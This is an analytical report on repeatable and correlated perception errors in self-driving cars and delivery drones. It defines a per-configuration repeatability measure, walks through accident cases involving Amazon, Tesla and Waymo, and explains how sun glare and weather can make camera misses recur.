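# Correlated failures in autonomous systems: errors that repeat under the same conditions, and yearly accident patterns

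## Random errors and repeatable errors

Correlated failures in autonomous systems are failures that tend to occur together or recur because they share a place, a time or a cause. This report covers road vehicles and drones that steer themselves with cameras and other sensors, all of which occasionally misperceive their surroundings. An average error rate does not distinguish random errors, which occur rarely and anywhere, regardless of the surroundings, from repeatable errors, which recur nearly every time the conditions are the same, such as when a vehicle rounds the same bend with the light from the same side.

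An encounter is one approach by one vehicle to one obstacle or signal. Its configuration is the combination of the obstacle or signal, its position, the direction of view and the light.

### From camera frames to a braking decision

Most automated vehicles work in a sequence that *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) summarises as perceive, plan, act. Perception software turns sensor data into an environment model, a digital representation of the vehicle's surroundings. Planning software uses that model to choose a manoeuvre, and the actuators carry it out. An object missing from the model does not influence the manoeuvre.

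A camera-based perception system receives a stream of still images, or frames. For each frame, a neural network returns candidate objects, each with a location, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The software discards candidates below a set score and usually compares several frames before it passes an object on. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the example of an aviation system that looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The network marks each image as containing a sign or not. If enough of 12 collected results are positive, in any order, the system confirms the sign and sends an alert to the crew or a signal to the brakes. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (about 15 metres per second), and the system must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. The pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft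 by 6 metres per second every second. Reaction and braking use up about 66 metres, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images.

A miss is a failure to detect or correctly classify something the system must respond to. Oboril and colleagues group misses with measurement errors that also make the planner treat a dangerous situation as safe, such as reporting a car as farther away than it is. The opposite error, a false alarm, can cause needless braking.

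One missed frame rarely matters. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that a vehicle can make up for a momentary lack of braking by braking harder, while an obstacle that stays undetected during the approach leads to a collision unless someone intervenes. A count of bad frames does not distinguish these cases. Oboril and colleagues give the example of 1,000 frames that contain either one miss lasting 500 frames or 100 misses of five frames each. The error rate is 0.5 either way, and they concede that their own model cannot distinguish the two because it treats every frame as a new situation. It is better to count missed encounters, meaning those in which detection fails for so long that the vehicle can no longer respond in time.

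### Measuring repeatability

The repeatability of an error, r(c), is the probability that the error occurs given configuration c. If P(c) is the share of all encounters that have configuration c, the overall frequency of the error is a sum over all configurations:

F = Σ P(c) · r(c)

For a random error, r(c) is the same in every configuration, and the outcome of one encounter does not affect the next. For a repeatable error, r(c) is close to 1 in certain configurations and close to 0 in all others.

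Two hypothetical systems show that the same sum, F, can come from different patterns of error. System R misses 1 encounter in 10,000 at random, so r(c) is 0.0001 for every configuration c. System S misses every encounter in one configuration, c*, which makes up 1 in 10,000 encounters, and misses no others. F is 0.0001 for both, and each should miss about 100 of a million encounters.

The two systems differ in how likely they are to repeat a miss. If the vehicle meets the configuration of a miss a second time, the probability that it misses again is Σ P(c) · r(c)² divided by F, which is 0.0001 for System R and 1 for System S. Other systems fall between these two. For example, a system that misses only in a configuration that makes up 2 in 10,000 encounters, and misses half of those, has the same F and a repeat probability of one half.

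In the sum, r(c) depends on the sensors and software, while P(c) depends on where and when the vehicle travels. The outer limit of P(c) is set by the operational design domain, which is the places, times and weather in which a system is meant to operate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) describes it as the specific conditions within which an automated driving system "is designed to function". An operator can remove all of System S's misses by keeping it out of c*, perhaps by closing one road to the vehicles for an hour each morning. No comparable restriction works for System R. A delivery van that uses System S and passes the critical spot at the critical minute every working day meets c* far more often than once in 10,000 encounters, so its miss rate rises with no change to the software.

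Oboril and colleagues estimate collision rates with a sum of the same form, with speed ranges in place of configurations. For each range, they multiply the miss rate by the probability of a traffic situation in which a miss would cause a collision, assuming that the two are independent. This holds for System R by construction, but for System S it depends on c*. The product is too low if c* is a stationary lorry in the vehicle's own lane, because every miss then occurs in a dangerous situation, and too high if c* is a sign beside an empty road.

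### Why a fixed network repeats an error only with some probability

A network that no longer learns is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Pai concludes that the network is either always right or always wrong on a given input, so the probability of error for a single image is either 0 or 1. He writes the overall failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of encountering each input that the network gets wrong.

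A configuration covers every image that the camera could record of that obstacle, from that direction, in that light. These images differ because sensor noise, vibration or a few centimetres of difference in the vehicle's path will change the pixels. The value r(c) is the share of these images, weighted by how often they arise, that produce the error. (For a whole encounter, x stands for the sequence of frames.) If a configuration fixed every pixel, r(c) would always be 0 or 1, but that configuration would practically never recur.

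Small changes in the input can alter a model's output. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) took two photographs of a water bottle one second apart with a phone that nobody touched in between. MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, labelled one photograph "water bottle" and the other "bubble". They also had five phone models photograph the same pictures on a screen in a darkened room. For between 14 and 17 per cent of the pictures, at least one phone's photograph was labelled correctly and another's was labelled wrongly. Labels for photographs from a single phone model disagreed much less.

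Newer papers on video call the same effect flicker. *COVTrack++* (2026), which presents a method for tracking objects, describes confidence scores that drop below the threshold from one frame to the next although the picture has hardly changed. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small devices, keeps a confirmed object for at most two missed frames, because windows of 5 or 8 frames left outdated boxes in the picture. For drone footage, *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) reports that 16 to 29 per cent of pixels changed their label between consecutive sampled frames, depending on the method, though a changed label does not necessarily mean a missed obstacle. Camera movement caused some of the changes, but correcting for it lowered one method's average only from 30 to 26 per cent.

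Errors can still repeat. Cidon and colleagues found that for most of the unstable pictures the classifier had low confidence whether it was right or wrong, so a little noise could change the result. Noise makes no difference when the classifier is not close to switching answers. Each phone was right on only 59 to 64 per cent of photographs, and the phones disagreed on at most 17 per cent of pictures, so by a rough estimate all five were wrong on about a quarter of the pictures or more. That is more than half of each phone's errors. The classifier is old and small and the pictures were shown on a screen, so the proportion may not carry over to a modern vehicle, but the results do show that one network can make both errors that vary with noise and errors that repeat. System S, with r(c*) exactly 1, is an idealisation; a real counterpart might have an r(c*) of 0.9.

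### Neighbouring terms

Safety engineers have an older vocabulary, and none of its terms quite coincides with "repeatable".

The terms **systematic failure** and **random hardware failure** come from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, uses the same two classes. Ladkin (2018) reproduces the IEC text in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or similar factors can eliminate it. Every failure of a safety-related system belongs to one class or the other. Ladkin warns that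 "random" does not have its statistical meaning here: "It means that your kit breaks." The classes are distinguished mainly by the source of a failure, and only secondarily by its pattern in time. Accordingly, *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of university slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, allows the rate of random hardware failures to change as a component wears out.

A note in the technical report ISO/TR 12489, reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, comes closest to r(c). According to the note, systematic failures occur with probability 1 when some conditions are met. This criterion is too strict for a camera unless the conditions include the value of every pixel.

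Sources disagree on whether a systematic failure can have a meaningful probability. According to the IEC text, nobody can quantify such failures accurately because the events leading to them are hard to predict. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) goes further and rejects random-failure measures for software as technically infeasible and unhelpful for finding design flaws. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) counters that leftover systematic faults add to the overall failure rate, even though existing standards set no numerical targets for software. Pai's sum supports this view in principle, because inputs arrive with certain frequencies even if the software doesn't change. In practice, though, somebody has to estimate P(c) and r(c) for configurations that nobody has thought of yet.

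A **triggering condition** is a circumstance in the surroundings that sets off unsafe behaviour even though no part is broken. The idea grew out of the revision of ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018, when, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), engineers realised that a device's limitations could violate a safety goal without any failure in the vehicle. This led to ISO 21448, which calls such limitations "functional insufficiencies" (ISO, 2022). According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, the triggering condition of a miss includes the missed object itself and anything else that contributed, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. False alarms also have triggering conditions. CCAM Taxonomy's *Triggering condition* (2024) gives the example of a road sign that an emergency braking system mistakes for a car ahead. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional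 insufficiencies as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe. A triggering condition need not cause unsafe behaviour every time. The same patch of fog might lead to a miss nine times in ten or once in a hundred, and r(c) is that rate.

A **common cause** is one circumstance that makes several components or vehicles fail, as when low sun dazzles two cameras at once. Common causes matter most where designers rely on backups. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* accepts two layers of protection as independent only if it can be shown that no common cause could disable both. A repeatable error, by contrast, can occur in a single component, such as one camera on one car.

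Two events have a **statistical correlation** if knowing whether one occurred changes the probability of the other. This doesn't mean that one causes the other, and it depends on which events are compared. Two encounters of System S, picked at random from different cities and hours, are practically uncorrelated. But if two vehicles of the same fleet (all the vehicles that run the same software) pass the same obstacle a minute apart, they share a configuration, and if that configuration is c*, both will fail to detect the obstacle.

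### Hard cases

Suppose a stone cracks one car's camera lens, and the crack scatters light from the left so badly that the car misses the same traffic signal every sunny afternoon. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies a damaged lens as a hardware fault, typically permanent or worsening, and places it under ISO 26262. Under IEC 61508 it would be a random hardware failure, if a stone counts as a degradation mechanism. Yet the misses are repeatable, though only for this car. The rest of the fleet runs the same software past the same signal without trouble, so r(c) has to refer to a particular vehicle as well as a configuration. If the whole production batch had weak lenses, the fault would lie in the manufacturing process, and the failures would be systematic and share a common cause.

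The case becomes even more complicated if the crack does harm only when condensation settles on the lens. Possenti and colleagues classify condensation as an environmental fault, which falls under ISO 21448, but they put combinations of this kind in a separate category, "synergistic" faults.

A systematic failure can cause random errors, just as the cracked lens, a random hardware failure, causes repeatable ones. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* mentions the race condition, a software defect in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same moment. This is a clear example of a systematic failure, because every copy of the software has the defect until someone changes the design. But if the timing of the threads is unrelated to the obstacle or the light, the resulting misses will scatter as System R's do.

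Morgan (2018), replying in the thread *Systematic and random error in systems*, finds the IEC definition of random hardware failure incomplete and gives the example of a few stray photons that flip a bit in memory. Nothing has worn out, and it is not obvious what design mistake one would correct. Oboril and colleagues list a radiation-induced bit flip among hardware faults. The error is easier to classify in terms of r(c). It is random, because the photons' arrival does not depend on what is in front of the camera.

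## Recorded failures that recurred at the same place

To estimate r(c) from accidents, an investigator needs to know how often a configuration led to a failure and how often vehicles encountered it without harm. Accident files usually contain only the failures. Even so, in five cases in the United States, a failure recurred at the same place, with the same obstacle, or with the same kind of obstacle. The cause is much better established in some of these cases than in others.

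### Tolleson: two drones, one crane

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone takes off vertically, then flies on wings at up to 73 miles per hour (117 km/h), according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. It follows a predefined route at an assigned altitude, according to ESA's 2025 study for flights around Kansas City, *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone*.

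On 1 October 2025 two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, wrote a separate account of each collision. An independent website republishes both, the first as NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* and the second as NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA*. Together they give this sequence:

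| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The mobile crane arrives at the building site |
| about 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the surrounding rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre, about 2 km away |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's data end about 150 feet (46 m) west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves |
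| 09:58:08 | Amazon loses contact with the second drone about 160 feet (49 m) east of the crane |

The crane was on the site during the morning scan, but nobody had raised it yet. Amazon's crews scanned twice a day, and the next scan was due around midday, so an obstacle that went up at 7:30 a.m. could stand for more than four hours before they looked for it. The planned route ran about 200 feet (61 m) above the ground, and the crane operator estimated that the boom reached about 197 feet (60 m). In outline, the common cause was a boom at flight height on a route that Amazon had checked before the crane was raised.

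Another cause is possible, because more than seven minutes passed between the end of the first drone's data and the departure of the second. The crane operator had stopped work and was looking into the first strike when the second came. None of the published accounts explains what Amazon's staff knew by 09:56, or whether losing one drone should have kept the next from taking off. The FLYING article quotes the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to "a systemic problem".

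An Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that an internal review had left the company confident "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them" (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). That is hard to assess without knowing whether the "detect and avoid" technology that ESA says the MK30 has was meant to cover a crane's boom. If it wasn't, neither drone missed anything it had to respond to, and the weak point was the scanning procedure. If it was, the technology failed twice in a row in good conditions. The NTSB recorded daylight, calm air, ten miles of visibility and no cloud ceiling. Nothing published so far ties the collisions to glare, backlight or a classifier that mistook the boom for something else.

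The flight data do not settle the matter either. The crane operator put both impacts at 150 to 165 feet, but the first drone was at about 200 feet when its data stopped, a second or two from the boom at cruising speed. The second drone dropped from about 200 feet to about 60 in its last four seconds. According to FLYING, it is unclear whether this happened before the impact. The drone was flying east, and contact with it was lost east of the crane, so at least the last part of the descent was probably a fall. A descent that began before the impact could mean that something on board had reacted.

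Both NTSB records have the status "Factual report" and contain no probable cause. The NTSB placed the collision in Class 3, a category of investigation that looks for safety issues behind an accident, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*.

Two strikes in two known passes are weak evidence for an r(c) of 1. A drone that hit the boom on only half of its passes would still hit it twice in a row one time in four. The crane had also been standing for almost two hours before the first strike. Any drone that flew the same line unharmed in that time would lower the estimate, but the published accounts do not give the number of such flights. Coincidence is still a poor explanation, since two independent accidents would be unlikely to involve the same boom on the same morning.

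Amazon paused its Arizona flights and resumed them on Friday 3 October. It added what its spokesperson called "enhanced visual landscape inspections" to watch for "moving obstructions such as cranes". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described this crane as stationary, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). More frequent inspections lower P(c) but do not change r(c), because a crane that goes up just after an inspection is as dangerous as before, though for a shorter time.

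No second crane strike has come to light, but MK30s have hit cables. On 18 November 2025, one clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, while climbing away from a customer's back garden. On 20 November 2026, another hit a fibre-optic cable at the same stage of a delivery in Huntington Woods, Michigan, and came down on a neighbour's garage, as Javed reported in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*. The head of Airspace Link, a company that coordinates drone traffic, told Javed that some locations "aren't mapped well enough" and that the remedy was probably more detection on the aircraft. The FAA and the NTSB are both investigating the Michigan crash, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026). Hitting thin cables over gardens may be a separate repeatable error. With nearly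 6,000 deliveries a day, though, we can't learn much about r(c) from two strikes until somebody counts how many drones climb past such cables safely.

### Joppa: one intersection, several red lights

The Tolleson drones met a temporary obstacle. At Joppa, Maryland, the place itself was permanent, and different cars failed there on different occasions.

On 7 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, opened investigation PE25012 into traffic violations by Teslas running Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and responds to traffic lights while the driver supervises. The investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. Its opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), lists 58 reports, which include 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The most common complaints were that cars entered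 intersections on a red light or moved into oncoming lanes.

NHTSA consulted the Maryland Transportation Authority and the State Police before it opened the case. It concluded that the red-light problem "may be repeatable", because several incidents had occurred at the same intersection in Joppa. It also said it understood that Tesla had "taken action to address the issue at this intersection". NHTSA has published little else about Joppa. It did not say how many incidents there were, on what dates or at what times of day they happened, or what action Tesla took.

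Later accounts have supplied missing details with more confidence than NHTSA showed. *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina, presents "may be repeatable" as a confirmed finding and describes the local action as a software change. It also says investigators thought the fault probably lay in the cars' decisions rather than in their reading of the signal, because some cars had stopped at the red light before driving on.

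NHTSA reported that some cars came to a complete stop first, but it drew no such conclusion. It also cited complaints that cars failed to detect the signal's state correctly or to display it in the cabin. A car that stops and then sets off may have taken another lane's green light for its own, which is a perception error, or it may equally have recognised the red light and planned badly. In the second case, Joppa would be a repeatable failure without a perception error.

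A rough calculation shows why several incidents at one junction caught NHTSA's attention. If, for illustration, 25 red-light incidents fell at random on 300,000 equally busy junctions, the chance that at least two would share a junction is about one in a thousand, because 25 incidents form 300 pairs and each pair has a 1 in 300,000 chance of matching. The real chance is higher, because some junctions are busier than others and police who have noticed one incident are more likely to report the next. Even so, the clustering makes a purely random error unlikely.

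r(c) may have been far below 1 even though the failures recurred at the same junction. Five failures in 5,000 passes (again an invented figure) would give an r(c) of 0.001. That could be far above the average for all junctions, but 999 cars in 1,000 would still get through without trouble. Complaints may also undercount failures, because FSD requires drivers to intervene, and a driver who brakes in time may never file one.

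Everything that the Joppa cars had in common is a candidate for the cause: the position of the signals, the layout of the lanes, the map data for the junction and the software. The light is a candidate too, but without times of day nobody outside the investigation can test it. (NHTSA examines Tesla crashes in glare and fog in a separate case.)

In a letter dated 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, NHTSA required Tesla to supply the coordinates, date and local time of every incident, along with the software version and the map version for that location. For each crash, Tesla must also state how the system classified the signals, whether the classification was accurate and whether it conflicted with the map. NHTSA could use the coordinates and times to look for other clusters like the one in Joppa, and the map versions to check whether incidents stopped after a correction.

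How widely the correction helps depends on what Tesla changed. Editing the map entry for one intersection could lower r(c) there without affecting junctions with a similar layout. A change to how the software matches signals to lanes could help everywhere, or could introduce a new error somewhere else. The December letter asks Tesla to describe every relevant modification and provide its evidence that the modification reduced the problem.

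Between the October document and the December letter, complaints to NHTSA rose from 44 to 62, crash reports filed under a standing federal order from 11 to 14, and media reports from 3 to 4. The total rose from 58 to 80, although more than one report can concern the same event. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, compared the 62 complaints in December with the 58 reports of all kinds in October, which understates the rise. These totals do not measure a failure rate, because the miles driven with FSD also changed and news of an investigation prompts people to complain. They also do not show whether the problem recurred in Joppa, because NHTSA has not broken them down by place.

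Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some of them to 23 February after Tesla cited the holidays and other requests it had to answer at the same time. NHTSA granted at least three more partial extensions, the latest on 20 March in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). In early September 2026, according to Sina, PE25012 was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and had not led to a recall. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), which runs to October, also lists no upgrade of the investigation.

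### Mountain View: a driver who had noticed the pattern

No one connected the incidents at Joppa until a regulator did. In Mountain View, California, an error killed a driver who had already experienced it in his car.

On 23 March 2018 Walter Huang was driving south on US Highway 101 in a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, an earlier Tesla driver-assistance system. The car steered into the paved wedge between the main lanes and a left exit, accelerated and struck the end of the concrete barrier at about 71 miles per hour (114 km/h). His family told investigators he had complained that the car had veered towards the same barrier on earlier trips.

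The NTSB concluded in 2020 that Autopilot had steered into the wedge because of its limitations. It also found that Huang did not respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. A crash cushion in front of the barrier might have softened the impact, but an earlier collision had crushed it and the road authority had not yet repaired it.

Road markings are the most likely common cause. A system that follows lane lines can mistake the edge of a widening wedge for the edge of its own lane, and it encounters the same lines on every commute. This explanation fits the earlier complaints, but the NTSB's phrase "system limitations" could cover other causes too.

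The case also shows how supervision can hide a repeatable error. As long as the driver corrects the steering, the error causes no crash and does not appear in accident statistics. The risk of a crash on a given trip is roughly r(c) multiplied by the probability that the driver is not paying attention at that spot. A driver who knows about the fault may watch more closely there, which lowers that probability, but a commuter who passes the spot hundreds of times a year faces the remaining risk on every trip.

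### Phoenix and Austin: the same obstacle in a different place

The same conditions can also recur because the obstacle moves. On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling through Phoenix. The pickup faced backwards and was angled across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured.

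Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup's orientation did not match the tow truck's. The cars had evidently detected a vehicle, so this too was a repeatable failure, but perhaps not a failure of detection. Waymo began installing a correction on 20 December, finished on 12 January 2024 and filed a recall for 444 vehicles that February. For a driverless fleet, a recall of this kind is a software update and a formal notice to NHTSA.

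Waymo's problem with school buses was not resolved as easily. American states require traffic to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. During the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, repeatedly recorded Waymo cars passing its stopped buses. The incidents happened at various places in the city, but all involved a school bus and its signals. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December.

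The district kept reporting violations after the update, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation. A repair can lower r(c) without bringing it to zero, but nobody can tell how much the update helped from the district's reports without a count of the buses the cars passed correctly. The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo declined.

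The five cases compare as follows:

| Case | Established cause | Inferred or open | Repair | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolleson, 2025 | Workers raised a crane at flight height after the morning scan | Whether the drones should have detected it; why the second drone took off | More inspections of the surroundings | No further crane strike known; two later cable strikes |
| Joppa, reported 2025 | None; several incidents at one intersection | Signal recognition, planning, map data or light | Unspecified action by Tesla at that intersection | Unknown; reports across the country rose from 58 to 80 |
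| Mountain View, 2018 | Autopilot steered into the wedge because of system limitations; the driver was distracted | That the lane markings caused both the crash and the earlier veering | No software repair specific to the site known | The driver had reported earlier episodes; later ones unknown |
| Phoenix, 2023 | Wrong prediction of a towed pickup's movement, by Waymo's own account | How often other badly towed vehicles would have set off the error | Software update and recall of 444 vehicles | No repeat known |
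| Austin, 2025–26 | Waymo's software let cars pass stopped school buses | Why the first update did not suffice | Software update and recall of 3,067 vehicles | Yes, after the update |

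## How light makes a perception error repeatable

Light is one of the possible causes at Joppa, and the physics of cameras explains how sunlight could make the same car fail in the same place again. Sunlight leads to a missed object through several steps, some of which depend almost entirely on the sun's position relative to the camera, while others depend on cloud, dust or a dirty windscreen.

### From sunlight to a miss

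A camera's image sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells, one for each pixel. During an exposure, each cell collects electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it, until it is full, or saturated. A full cell returns the highest possible value, no matter how much more light arrives. Suppose, with invented figures, that each cell holds 10,000 electrons, and that the sky near the sun would produce 40,000 and a white lorry in front of it 15,000. Both are recorded as 10,000, so the lorry's edge disappears from the image, and no later processing can restore it. In *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment*, Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang (2022) cite saturation as the reason direct sun could be a major problem for driver-assistance systems that rely on cameras alone.

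Cutting the exposure time to a quarter restores the edge between the lorry and the sky, because the sky now produces 10,000 electrons per cell and the lorry 3,750. But the dark parts of the picture also get a quarter of the light, so a pedestrian in the shade who produced 100 electrons per cell now produces 25. Because photons arrive at random, the noise is roughly the square root of the count, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 10 to 5. Cameras built for cars usually combine long and short exposures, which lets them handle a wider, but still limited, range of brightness.

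Lens flare occurs when some sunlight reflects back and forth between the glass surfaces of the lens, or scatters from dust and scratches on the windscreen, and lands on sensor cells that should have recorded something else. It can form bright spots or a pale veil over the whole picture, even when the sun is just outside the frame. The contrast between a background of brightness B and an object of brightness O in front of it is (B − O)/B. A veil of brightness V adds the same amount to both, which reduces the contrast to (B − O)/(B + V). With B = 1,000, O = 500 and V = 4,000, it drops from 0.5 to 0.1.

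A low sun also reduces contrast without causing flare. An object between the camera and the sun is shaded on the side facing the camera. Its colours and surface detail are compressed into the few darkest values, often leaving only an outline. If the object is pale and the sky behind it is hazy, the outline may disappear too. When the low sun is behind the car, its light can reflect from an unlit traffic signal so strongly that the lamp looks lit, which traffic engineers call a phantom signal.

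A low sun also casts long shadows. The length of a shadow on level ground is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. A person 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow of about 2 metres when the sun is at 40 degrees and more than 20 metres when it is at 5 degrees. Shadows of that length cross lane lines, break up the outlines of other objects and create dark edges on the road where there is no solid object.

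Low sun changes the camera image, but it causes a missed detection only if the network cannot handle the change. Networks are best at recognising what appeared often in their training data. Few training images show a pedestrian silhouetted against the sun, with glare over the image and a shadow pointing at the car, because the sun is low for only a small part of the day and most roads point away from it. This gap in the training data affects every vehicle in the fleet in the same way until somebody retrains the network.

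Whether the resulting error repeats depends on how far the light pushes the confidence score below the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and noise shifts the score by up to 0.1 in either direction. If glare lowers a stopped car's score from 0.9 to 0.5, the system detects the car in some frames and misses it in others, but if glare lowers the score to 0.2, the system misses the car in every frame.

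### What returns with the sun and what does not

On a level road, the angle θ between the camera's line of sight and the sun follows from the solar elevation h and the difference Δ between the sun's azimuth and the car's heading:

cos θ = cos h · cos Δ

With the sun 10 degrees high and 15 degrees to one side, θ is about 18 degrees, and the sun appears in a typical forward-facing camera's image. Saturation around the sun, reflections inside a clean lens, backlighting, and the length and direction of shadows all follow from this geometry. Because the road determines the car's heading, a car that takes the same bend with the sun in the same position records nearly the same light. The sun returns to almost the same position at the same time the next day, but it moves about one degree every four minutes, so half an hour makes more difference than a day.

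On a straight road, glare from scattered sunlight can easily last for a whole approach, because the sun hardly moves in the 7.5 seconds or so that a car takes to cover 100 metres at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h). Exact alignment between the sun and an object is briefer. A traffic signal 3.5 metres above the camera appears 2 degrees above the horizon from 100 metres away and 5 degrees from 40 metres, so a sun at 5 degrees is directly behind it only for a moment.

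Cloud removes direct sunlight and most of the flare and shadows it causes. Since light is part of the configuration, a cloudy morning and a clear one at the same spot are different configurations. Cloud therefore makes c* rarer but doesn't change r(c*). Suppose r(c*) is 0.9 in clear sunshine, the sky is clear on six mornings in ten, and the system never fails under cloud. Someone who records only place and time will see a miss on 54 per cent of mornings, and the error will look half random even though light explains most of the variation.

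Dust and fog appear regardless of where the sun is, but their effect partly depends on its position. Fine particles scatter much of the light forwards, so a thin haze that is harmless with the sun behind the car can be blinding with the sun ahead. Thick enough fog hides objects from a camera whichever way it faces. Dirt on a windscreen acts like the cracked lens, but only until someone cleans it.

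### What radar and lidar change

Radar sends out radio waves a few millimetres long and measures their echoes. The sun emits a negligible amount of radiation at these wavelengths, so glare, backlighting and shadows do not affect radar. Fog and dust weaken its signal only slightly. But its picture is coarse. It may detect a stopped car but not clearly distinguish it from a sign or a bridge, and it cannot tell a red signal from a green one.

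Lidar measures distance with its own pulses of infrared laser light, so it does not need the sun to light an object from the right side. Sunlight contains the same wavelengths, and a lidar pointed at the sun picks up extra noise, although a narrow filter blocks most of it. Water in the air is a bigger problem. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* that droplets in heavy rain can keep lidar from detecting objects. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* claims without a source that glare, fog and dust have little effect on radar or lidar. This is true of radar, but fog affects lidar more than the claim suggests.

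Both sensors can therefore prevent the sun's angle from causing the system to miss a lorry, a barrier or a person, but neither can replace the camera for reading the colour of a traffic signal.

### Experiments with sun and weather

Cummings and colleagues wrote in 2022 that drivers often complained about sun glare but that formal study of its effect on driver assistance was limited. Later experiments have established less about that effect than their summaries suggest.

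In the abstract of a 2026 paper on work done at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev and colleagues report that fog and low sun had the greatest impact on perception. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. Five object detectors, all trained on the same general collection of photographs, processed the images, and the team averaged their confidence scores for the sign. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the distance it needs to stop on a dry road. The main series contained 972 scenarios, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, solar azimuth and solar elevation with four degrees of obstruction. Another 1,056 scenarios had finer steps, harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction, including trees and graffiti.

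Fog density and solar elevation were the most influential weather settings. The main series used solar elevations of about 57, 23 and −10 degrees, the last of which puts the sun below the horizon and the scene in darkness. The ranking therefore shows that the detectors struggle in the dark, but provides almost no evidence about glare. If glare had driven the result, one would also expect a strong effect from azimuth, which determines whether the car faces the sun, but azimuth was not among the top two factors.

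Vassilev and colleagues describe one scenario in the second series as severe sun glare. The car drives towards the sun, and the stop sign has altered colours, contrast and texture. But the solar elevation is again −10 degrees, so no direct sunlight would reach a real camera. Another scenario also alters the sign's colours, contrast and texture, but has clear weather and the sun at 75 degrees. The average confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.40 in both, so the altered sign is enough to explain the failure. A test of glare would need an unobstructed, normal sign and a low sun in clear air, and none of the eight simulated scenarios that the team describes in detail combines these.

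The team measured sensitivity partly by how much the five detectors disagreed. Disagreement is small when all five miss the sign, so a ranking based on it can overlook the most repeatable misses. The team recognises this problem and encountered it on a real road. When a person partly blocked a stop sign and the test car approached at 25 miles per hour (40 km/h), all five detectors scored the sign practically zero until the car was 19 metres away, its stopping distance at that speed.

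Tests of production cars in real sunlight have measured takeover alerts rather than missed detections. In *Individual Differences Dominate Variation in ADAS Takeover Alert Behavior*, Bauchwitz and Cummings (2022) tested three cars of the same make and model. Cummings and colleagues summarise that work as showing a possible relationship between the sun's position and delays in telling the driver to take over after the lane markings had disappeared. They also report that alerts varied within a single car and between the three cars. According to the title, individual differences dominated the variation, so the sun was at most a secondary influence.

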